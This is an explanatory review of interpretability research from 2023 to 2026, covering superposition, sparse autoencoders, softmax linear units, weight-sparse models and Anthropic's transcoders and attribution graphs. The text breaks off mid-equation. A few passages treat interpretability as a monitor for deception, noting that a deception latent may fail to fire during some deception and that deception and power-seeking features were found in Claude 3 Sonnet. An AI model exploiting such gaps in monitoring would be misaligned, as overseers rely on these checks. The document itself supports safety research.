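# How interpretability research moved between dictionary learning and interpretable training, 2023–2026

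## Superposition and the two ways of dealing with it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what information neural networks represent internally and the steps by which they turn an input into an output. Researchers in the field hope to predict and control AI systems better than anyone can by watching outputs alone. A basic obstacle is that the individual parts of a network seldom have a single meaning. Researchers have two main ways of dealing with this. They can decompose a finished model's internal states into more readable parts, usually with the help of a second, smaller network, or they can train the model differently so that its own parts are readable to begin with.

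### Neurons, activations and the residual stream

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with every input. The activations of a layer with 512 neurons form a vector, a list of 512 numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron.

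Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers, which move information between tokens, alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately and contain most of what researchers call neurons. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its result to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

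Interpreting a network would be fairly easy if each neuron stood for one thing. Some neurons do, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, but many respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Neurons like these are called polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one kind of thing. A researcher learns little from seeing a polysemantic neuron fire, because any of several unrelated inputs could have caused it.

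### How a network can hold more features than neurons

Interpretability researchers usually describe what a network represents in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in Korean", and the common assumption is that it corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender. Such a direction need not coincide with the axis of a single neuron. In an MLP layer, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to expect features to align with neurons. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate its axes and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the model computes. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable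 Features in Language Models*, therefore see little reason to expect its features to align with single coordinates.

In superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons (or, in the residual stream, dimensions) by giving each feature its own combination of them. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are *almost* at right angles, and that number grows exponentially with n. Using these directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others that share its dimensions look slightly active too.

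The smallest interesting case is three features in two dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), another Anthropic paper, points out that if the features matter equally and are equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. The three directions could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The network stores the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction, then applies a ReLU.

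| Active features | Stored vector | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, it is recovered perfectly, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength. When three are active, their directions cancel and none is recovered.

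How well this works depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is on (at 1) with probability p, independently of the others, and compare the triangle with giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third. At p = 0.5, the triangle has an expected squared error of about 0.56 and the alternative 0.5, so dropping a feature is slightly better. At p = 0.01, the triangle's error is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.01, about 66 times larger. This is why sparse features, those that are rarely active, make superposition possible. Many features of language are extremely sparse. For example, most tokens have nothing to do with any particular minor public figure.

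The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. For a purely linear network, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that the loss (the error that training minimises) behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the direction for feature i and Iᵢ is how much that feature matters. The first term falls when the network represents a feature at full length. The second rises whenever two directions are not perpendicular. For three equally important features, the triangle scores 0 + 1.5 and dropping one feature scores 1 + 0, so a linear network gains nothing from the triangle. Once a ReLU discards negative interference, and inputs mostly contain one active feature at a time, the second term for the triangle vanishes.

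Elhage and colleagues tested this by training very small networks on artificial data. In one experiment, the network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. The switches between arrangements were abrupt, and the researchers compare them to phase changes in physics. Another experiment showed that networks can compute in superposition as well as store features in it. Calculating an absolute value with ReLU neurons normally takes two neurons per feature, but networks with 40 neurons learned useful approximations for far more than 20 features.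 As the 100 input features became sparser, the neurons went from monosemantic to highly polysemantic.

Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far these results carry over to real language models, especially the tidy geometry. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons would be expected if the hypothesis were true, but they can have other causes. Their survey cites work in which such neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons for every feature. A method that removes superposition therefore doesn't necessarily remove polysemanticity.

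### Three strategies from 2022

Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature in a model for safety reasons. With such a list, researchers could begin to make claims about what a model does *not* do, for example that no feature related to deception takes part in a given computation. The list of neurons would be that list if the model had no superposition and its features aligned with neurons, but with superposition nobody knows in advance how many features there are or which directions represent them.

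They named three ways out:

- Create models without superposition.
- Take an ordinary model and find, after training, an "overcomplete basis", which is a set of directions more numerous than the dimensions that describes where its features lie.
- Combine the two, by changing the model enough to make the later search easier.

They thought superposition was easy to remove in toy models, where a penalty on the hidden activations eliminates it but raises the loss. In real models, they expected removing it to reduce performance substantially, because a network with superposition may perform as well as a much larger one without it. They saw a possible way around this, since the main constraint on developers is computation rather than the number of neurons. If a model spent computation only on the neurons active for a given input, developers could split a polysemantic neuron into several dedicated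 ones with little extra computation. The abrupt switches in the toy experiments also encouraged them, by suggesting that superposition can disappear completely rather than just shrink.

The second strategy is attractive because it doesn't affect the model's performance, but it makes the features harder to find. Researchers must recover a long list of feature values from a shorter list of activations, which is impossible in general and becomes feasible only because most of the feature values are zero. The third strategy usually reduces superposition only partly. Even a slight reduction, which Elhage and colleagues expected to have almost no effect on performance, might make the features easier to find.

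### Decomposing a finished model: the sparse autoencoder

The search for such a set of directions is called dictionary learning. Neuroscientists applied it to natural images in the 1990s. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) became the dominant version in interpretability research. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. published SAEs for language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023.

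What goes in is an activation vector x, recorded at one place in the model while it processes one token. The SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a dictionary entry, a direction of length 1. The number fᵢ(x) is how strongly that entry is present in x, and b is a constant offset. The entries are called latents, and researchers hope that each corresponds to one feature. In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, x had 512 numbers and the dictionary had 4,096 latents.

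The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

Here Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights and bₑ a set of learned offsets. The ReLU ensures that no strength is negative and lets many of them be exactly zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions according to these strengths and returns x̂, the reconstruction of x. The reconstruction shows how much the SAE has captured, while the short list of active latents is what researchers read. To find out what a latent means, they look at the texts on which it is active, or change its strength and see how the model's predictions change.

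Training adjusts the dictionary and the encoder together to minimise, on average over a very large number of activation vectors,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty), and λ sets how heavily it counts. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but small changes to the weights don't affect the count, so it provides no gradient for training. The directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

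The triangle from earlier shows how the penalty favours feature directions. When only the second feature is active, the input is x = (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary whose entries lie along the axes needs two latents with strengths 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. A dictionary that contains the feature's own direction needs one latent at strength 1. Both rebuild x perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty.

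Dictionary-learning algorithms stronger than the SAE exist, but they solve a new optimisation problem for each vector. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE partly because it scales to billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger method might recover information that the model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's MLP layers.

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but it doesn't directly measure whether the features are understandable or match the units the model computes with. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric for how well an SAE was working, like the loss in most of machine learning, but found none that satisfied them.

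### Training a readable model: sparse activations and sparse weights

Interpretable training means training a model under constraints meant to make its parts readable, so that researchers have less to decompose afterwards. The idea long predates language models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces it to small models such as decision trees and linear models, whose workings a person can inspect directly. For large networks, the constraint is usually some form of sparsity, and two quite different kinds of sparsity have similar names.

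*Activation sparsity* limits how many neurons are active on any one input. All the connections remain, and a different small set of neurons may fire on the next input. An SAE imposes this kind of sparsity on its own latents; the same constraint on the model itself, during training, is a version of the first strategy of 2022. (Anthropic's researchers found that it doesn't suffice to make neurons monosemantic.)

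*Weight sparsity* limits how many connections exist. Training fixes most of the weights at zero for every input. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, each neuron has on average one incoming connection, which a researcher can trace by hand. A neuron with few connections may still fire on most inputs, and a neuron that fires on only one token in ten thousand may depend on all 1,000 inputs when it does.

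*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which combine the two constraints. In the sparsest versions, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, and a milder limit allows at most one in four activations to be nonzero. Mixture-of-experts models divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each input, but they are not weight-sparse in this sense because nearly all their weights are nonzero.

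An SAE breaks up a model's activations but leaves its weights unchanged, so the connections between the features it finds may still be tangled. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call a problem of this kind weight superposition, and regard it as central to explaining a model's behaviour in general rather than one example at a time.

Most of the work described below was done by four groups. Anthropic set aside the first strategy and committed to SAEs in October 2023. Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research in 2025. OpenAI presented its weight-sparse transformers in November 2025. The start-up Goodfire has taken up what it calls intentional design, the use of interpretability tools to choose what a model learns during training.

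## Why Anthropic gave up on training models without superposition

Before turning to SAEs, Anthropic's researchers tried to build language models whose neurons would be readable without decomposition. They thought that even a model too weak for practical use would be valuable for research. By October 2023, they had concluded that the approach was "more fundamentally non-viable". They based this conclusion partly on experiments and partly on a calculation about a single neuron. The calculation is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs.

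### Softmax linear units

In an ordinary transformer, each MLP neuron applies its activation function to its own input, whatever the other neurons are doing. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons compete. They replaced the usual function with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer, and the multiplication works entry by entry. The softmax converts the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest entries. In rounded numbers:

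- (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes (2, 0, 2, 0), because large values suppress small ones.
- (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0).
- (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. This should make training more likely to give features their own neurons.

On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. The researchers recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a standard operation that shifts and rescales a vector to a fixed average and spread. With the LayerNorm, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

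To measure interpretability, some of the researchers spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 snippets of text on which it fired strongly, without knowing which model it came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without. The researchers examined 60 neurons from each model, so the 64-layer gap is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

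The LayerNorm also undoes part of what SoLU does. Suppose a feature occupies two of four neurons equally, as (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU shrinks this to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but LayerNorm turns both the original and the shrunken vector into (1, 1, −1, −1), so later layers receive the feature at full strength. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this let the models "smuggle" features through in small activations. One of them sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal check of one neuron, and he wasn't blinded. But it fits the models' performance, which got worse when SoLU made superposition harder and recovered when the LayerNorm made it possible again.

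The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand many neurons in the earliest layers, where they had previously made almost no progress. But they later lost confidence in their measurement, which relied on each neuron's strongest firings. In a note added after publication, they explain that these firings only show whether a neuron has one meaning *when it fires strongly*. Further experiments had made them doubt that this reveals much about the neuron in general, especially once researchers optimise for it. By 2023, Bricken and colleagues thought SoLU might make some neurons more interpretable while making others even less so.

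### Dedicated neurons in toy models, and one-hot activations

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) reported a more encouraging result. Its networks had to recover 512 possible features, about eight of them active at a time, from a compressed input of 64 numbers. With 1,024 neurons, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. One network gave 503 of the features exactly one dedicated neuron each. The researchers steered training towards such solutions by starting the neurons' biases at about −1, so that no neuron fired at first, and letting the biases rise slowly. If real models behaved the same way, one could get readable neurons without increasing the loss by choosing among equally good solutions.

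In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues, including Jermyn and Schiefer from the toy study, report that later work on more realistic tasks suggested the equal losses were specific to the toy study's task.

Anthropic also tried to force activations to be sparse during training, in the extreme case making them one-hot, so that only one neuron was active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a network can't represent a feature by a combination of neurons that never fire together. Yet Brian Chen, who ran the experiments, produced models whose neurons typically fired alone but could still be polysemantic, responding to several features. The paper covers these runs in a few sentences and doesn't give the models' losses or the share of neurons that stayed polysemantic, so its argument relies heavily on its explanation of why this happened.

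### One neuron and four features

The explanation, under the heading "Why not use architectural approaches?", uses an example that Chen devised. In it, a model has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. Each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features (A, B, C or D), and each feature determines a different next token. The model's prediction can depend only on whether the neuron fired.

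Language models train on cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron fires and spreads its prediction evenly over the tokens for B, C and D when it doesn't. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens.

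| | Neuron fires on A only | Neuron fires on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when it fires | 0 | ln 2 |
| Loss when it doesn't | ln 3 | ln 2 |
| Average cross-entropy | (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The polysemantic neuron gives a lower cross-entropy loss because partial information about every input reduces the loss more than precise information about a quarter of them. This happens without superposition, since the model represents A and B in the same direction and a later step can't tell them apart.

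One can see why by treating the neuron as the answer to a yes-or-no question about the input. The average loss equals ln 4 minus the information in the answer, which is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron fires. This is largest when p = 1/2. A neuron dedicated to a rare feature almost never fires, so its answer carries little information, and training can lower the loss by making it respond to other features too.

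The result changes under squared error, which compares the predicted probabilities with 1 for the right token and 0 for the others. When the neuron fires only on A, each of the other inputs has an error of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3. Those inputs are three quarters of all inputs, so the average error is 0.5. When the neuron fires on A and B, every input has an error of (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5. In general, a group of k features that the model can't tell apart adds (k − 1)/4 to the average. The average therefore depends on the number of groups, which is two in both cases, and not on how the features are divided between them.

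When some features are more common than others, the two losses can favour opposite solutions. Suppose A occurs 34% of the time and the others 22% each. Cross-entropy still favours firing on A and B (a loss of 0.68, against 0.73 for A alone), while squared error favours firing on A alone (0.44, against 0.49 for A and B). Bricken and colleagues similarly remarked that squared error may actively favour monosemantic solutions when some features matter more than others.

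Cross-entropy training gives a language model an incentive to lump features together, which Anthropic's researchers saw as a reason to decompose models after training. But an SAE trains on the squared error of its reconstruction, which creates no comparable incentive. If an SAE with one latent has to reconstruct the four correct answers, each a one-hot vector, it is equally accurate whether the latent represents A alone or both A and B. The latent's average activation is about 0.29 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the SAE's sparsity penalty favours the monosemantic latent.

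### What the example leaves out

Bricken and colleagues concluded from the example and the one-hot experiments that models trained on cross-entropy will generally represent more features polysemantically rather than fewer monosemantically. They also said they didn't believe architectural changes could produce fully monosemantic language models, a claim that covers much more than sparse activations.

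The example assumes that neurons are scarce. If the model had three neurons, at most one of which could fire at a time, A, B and C could each have their own neuron, and D could be represented by no neuron firing. The loss would be zero and every neuron would be monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues extend their example to larger networks by pointing out that only one neuron fires at a time in the limit of sparsity, so that neuron can be considered by itself. But whether the loss is lower when this neuron responds to several features depends on whether other neurons are available to represent some of them. With two neurons and six equally likely features, sharing the features out in three groups of two again gives a lower loss (0.69) than dedicating each neuron to one feature and leaving the other four indistinguishable (0.92).

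Training without superposition would therefore depend on whether a language model could have enough neurons. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the more monosemantic solutions had slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons for 512 features, and slightly lower loss with more neurons than features. Wider layers take more computation unless the model can skip its idle neurons, as Elhage and colleagues hoped in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

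A strong practical objection to this is that a layer with a neuron for each feature might have to be more than 256 times as wide. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and they kept finding rarer features with larger dictionaries. But this objection is about cost, which they claimed wasn't the fundamental problem. Dictionary learning doesn't avoid the cost either. They estimated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron, for one layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and that training such SAEs might be more expensive than training the original model.

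The example also has no penalty for firing. If we add a penalty c each time the neuron fires, the average loss is 0.82 + c/4 for firing on A alone and 0.69 + c/2 for firing on A and B. For c between about 0.52 and 2.25, firing on A alone is the best option, even under cross-entropy. I wouldn't rely much on this as a practical fix, because the right penalty depends on how common a feature is. To isolate a feature that occurs in one token in 10,000, c would have to be around 9, but with c that high, a neuron for a feature found in a quarter of all tokens would have the lowest loss if it never fired.

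The example doesn't constrain the neuron's weights, so the neuron can respond to any set of features. Suppose instead that A, B, C and D arrive on four separate inputs and that the neuron may have only one nonzero incoming weight. It can then separate one feature from the other three, but it can't group A with B, which rules out the lower-loss polysemantic solution. The argument against sparse activations therefore doesn't carry over to sparse weights. This doesn't show that sparse weights produce monosemantic neurons, since the inputs in a real network may themselves be mixtures of features.

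The evidence on sparse weights at the time was discouraging but limited. Jermyn and colleagues tried removing connections to reduce the computation wide layers needed, and found that even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same computation. They picked the remaining connections at random and kept them fixed throughout training, and they thought a more sophisticated method might avoid the problem. OpenAI's later weight-sparse transformers let training determine which connections to keep.

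A model can be easier to read than an ordinary one without being fully monosemantic. I think the 2023 argument is decent evidence that sparse activations alone won't give every feature its own neuron at a realistic model size, but weak evidence against interpretable training as a whole.

Later surveys report Anthropic's conclusion without examining the example. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) gives "unmanageable loss" as the reason purely monosemantic models are infeasible, which is closer to what Anthropic expected in 2022 than to what it argued in 2023. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats the question as unsettled, citing one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity and model capacity rose together.

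### Why Anthropic chose a weak form of dictionary learning

Anthropic changed direction some months before the October paper. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reports that the interpretability team had concluded from a series of ad hoc experiments that quick fixes wouldn't solve superposition, and was now concentrating on dictionary learning. The team leaned towards SAEs over the established algorithms, even though it had found SAEs more fragile and more sensitive to training settings.

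Bricken and colleagues valued the SAE's ability to scale because many features are rare, and they believed they needed a very large and varied dataset to find them. They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors.

Their worry that other methods might be "too strong" comes from the difficulty of the mathematical problem. Recovering a long sparse list from a shorter vector is NP-hard in its exact form, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. A neural network's next layer isn't solving that problem, so a powerful search could extract a feature that the activations contain in principle but no later layer can read. Researchers could learn something about the input from such a feature, but nothing about how the model computes its output. An SAE has a weaker encoder, so it should find only features that the model can read.

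A readable feature isn't necessarily one the transformer uses, though, as the paper's own control experiment illustrates. The researchers also trained an SAE on a transformer with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The SAE still produced many latents that each responded to a single token. When a language model scored how well short explanations predicted each latent's activity, the latents from the random transformer had a higher median score than those from the trained one, but human ratings favored the trained one. Bricken and colleagues noted that the single-token latents fit the hypothesis that dictionary learning picks up features of the dataset rather than the transformer's own representations, which is a version of the problem that a weak encoder was supposed to prevent.

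## Anthropic's scaling of sparse autoencoders and transcoders

By the end of 2023, Anthropic had found readable latents in a very small transformer. Over the next two years, its researchers applied SAEs to a commercial model and then turned to transcoders, a related kind of network that also shows how features affect one another.

### The one-layer model of 2023

Bricken and colleagues chose a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons because it was roughly the simplest language model that nobody could explain. Anthropic's researchers had already analysed a one-layer model without an MLP by rewriting its computation to eliminate the hidden states, but the ReLU in an MLP layer makes that impossible.

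Their SAEs had between 1 and 256 latents per neuron. In the researchers' subjective judgement, training on more data made the latents sharper. Some latents stopped firing during training, so the team periodically reset these "dead" latents to match activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

Anthropic's researchers had no single measure of a dictionary's quality, so they set three conditions for a useful one. First, researchers should be able to describe the texts on which each latent fires. Second, they should be able to describe how changing the latent's strength affects the rest of the model, and this should fit the first description. Third, the latents together should account for a significant part of what the layer contributes to the model's predictions. The second condition is a fairly independent check, because the SAE's training doesn't use the transformer's output.

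For some latents, the first condition can be tested almost mechanically. If a latent seems to respond to Arabic script or DNA sequences, one can compute how much more likely such tokens are when it is active. Most latents don't correspond to such a clear-cut set of tokens, so the team also needed human ratings and explanations written by a language model. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really made of features or features are just a convenient description.

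### Thirty-four million latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether the 2023 result would carry over to a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training SAEs on it takes less compute, and a feature spread over neurons in several earlier layers should appear there in one place.

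The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. The team varied both and found that the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power law as compute increased. They used this trend to decide how long to train the largest SAE. This method uses the SAE's loss as a proxy for its quality. SAEs with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but the researchers had little confidence that loss was the best measure.

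| Latents in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Latents still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many latents in use. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens, so some latents counted as dead may fire rarely. A latent that fires on average once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of not firing in a 10-million-token sample.

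Each SAE had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained share, up to 35%, doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour depends on what the SAE missed, since a small component of a vector can have large effects.

Many of the latents were abstract. One fired on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. Another fired on many kinds of programming errors, including misspelled variables, division by zero and invalid arguments, but not on a typo in ordinary English. A third fired on the names of functions that perform addition, including those that do so only by calling another function.

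To check such labels, the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four latents from 0 to 3 by how well the text matched the proposed label. Strong activations almost always matched, and weak ones matched less often. The team picked these four because they were easy to describe, so a comparison of 100 random latents with 100 random neurons is better evidence about the typical latent. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activity on new text, and its predictions were significantly better on average for the latents than for the neurons. Most of the latents checked also didn't closely match any single neuron. For 82% of those checked in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3.

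These tests show that a concept is present when its latent fires, but they don't measure how reliably the latent fires when the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found much harder to assess. As a basic check, they tried the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages, and the bridge latent was the most active one each time. This limitation matters for the safety case that Elhage and colleagues made in 2022, because if a deception latent doesn't fire during some kinds of deception, its inactivity is poor evidence that a model is being honest.

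The researchers also fixed latents at artificial values while the model ran. With the bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With the programming-error latent at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. With the same latent at minus five times its maximum, the model was given faulty code and produced the output the code would have had without the bug. With the addition latent at five times its maximum, the model reported that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3.

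These strengths lie far outside the normal range, so the experiments show what a latent's direction can make the model do rather than what it usually does. There was some further evidence for the addition latent, which was among the ten latents with the largest estimated effect on the answer when the model worked out the result of code containing an addition.

Templeton and colleagues named two main limits. Their set of features was incomplete, and they had no rigorous way to tell whether the features captured the model's computations. They also found features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, but cautioned against concluding much from their existence. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel, so having one doesn't mean that the model lies.

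### Why readable features are not enough

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the model. With SAEs at two depths, a researcher might see a latent for Dallas active in an earlier layer and a latent for Texas active in a later one. The SAEs wouldn't show how the first led to the second, because the model's polysemantic neurons lie in between.

How much a feature contributes to a neuron's output can depend on which other features are present. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(u + v − 1), where u and v are the strengths of two features, each either 0 or 1. The neuron fires only when both features are present, so removing u changes the output from 1 to 0 if v is present and changes nothing if v is absent. Researchers can measure u's effect on one particular input, but the result may not hold for other inputs.

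A transcoder gets around this by imitating the layer instead of describing the activations at one point. If x is what an MLP layer receives and y is what it returns, the transcoder approximates y as

y ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,  with fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The direction eᵢ determines what latent i responds to, and dᵢ is what the latent adds to the output. As with an SAE, training minimises the squared error plus a sparsity penalty. The only difference is that the target is the layer's output rather than its input.

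In the example, a transcoder could have one latent for "u and v together". That latent still needs a ReLU, but it has a readable meaning and its input is the sum u + v − 1. If an earlier latent s has strength aₛ, it directly contributes aₛ(dₛ · eₜ) to the input of a later latent t through the residual stream, ignoring the rescaling that the model applies between layers. The dot product dₛ · eₜ is the same for every prompt, so it works like the weight between two neurons.

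### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The approximation of the output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ≤ℓ W(k→ℓ) a(k)

where a(k) is the list of latent strengths at layer k and W(k→ℓ) contains the directions those latents add at layer ℓ. Researchers train all the layers together, adding up the squared errors.

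They also replaced the L1 penalty with one proportional to tanh(c · strength), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The L1 penalty for a latent at strength 10 is ten times the penalty for one at strength 1, whereas the tanh penalty can be almost the same for both. The tanh penalty therefore comes closer to counting the active latents while still providing a gradient.

Cross-layer transcoders write to many layers because models often repeat a step. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them into latents at the first layer. On a similar prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer version and 3.7 with the ordinary transcoders.

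This simplification has drawbacks. In Anthropic's smaller test model, which has 17 layers of latents, each latent needs an average of nine output directions instead of one, assuming every layer has the same number of latents. The shorter path may also misrepresent the model. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other layer by layer, but the cross-layer version did not show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, their description of it is unfaithful.

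Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, its lightweight commercial model at the time.

| Model | Latents in the largest transcoder | Active per token, on average | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

### The replacement model

The researchers then replaced every MLP layer with the transcoder's output, left the attention layers unchanged, and called the result a replacement model. This is a demanding test because an error in an early layer changes the input to later layers, and errors can build up.

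The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original model in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excluded the easy tokens, so agreement on all text might well be higher. The figure doesn't apply to Haiku.

A model that is wrong this often isn't much use for studying a particular prompt, so the researchers build a corrected version called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's approximation, and add this difference back as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns (which tokens each position draws information from) and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original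 model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

### Computing and pruning an attribution graph

In the local replacement model, everything between one latent and the next is linear. Researchers can therefore split the input to each latent into separate contributions and draw them as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents at each token, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. An edge from s to t has the value

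A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. For each latent, the incoming edges add up to its input before the ReLU. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other along all possible paths is

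B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

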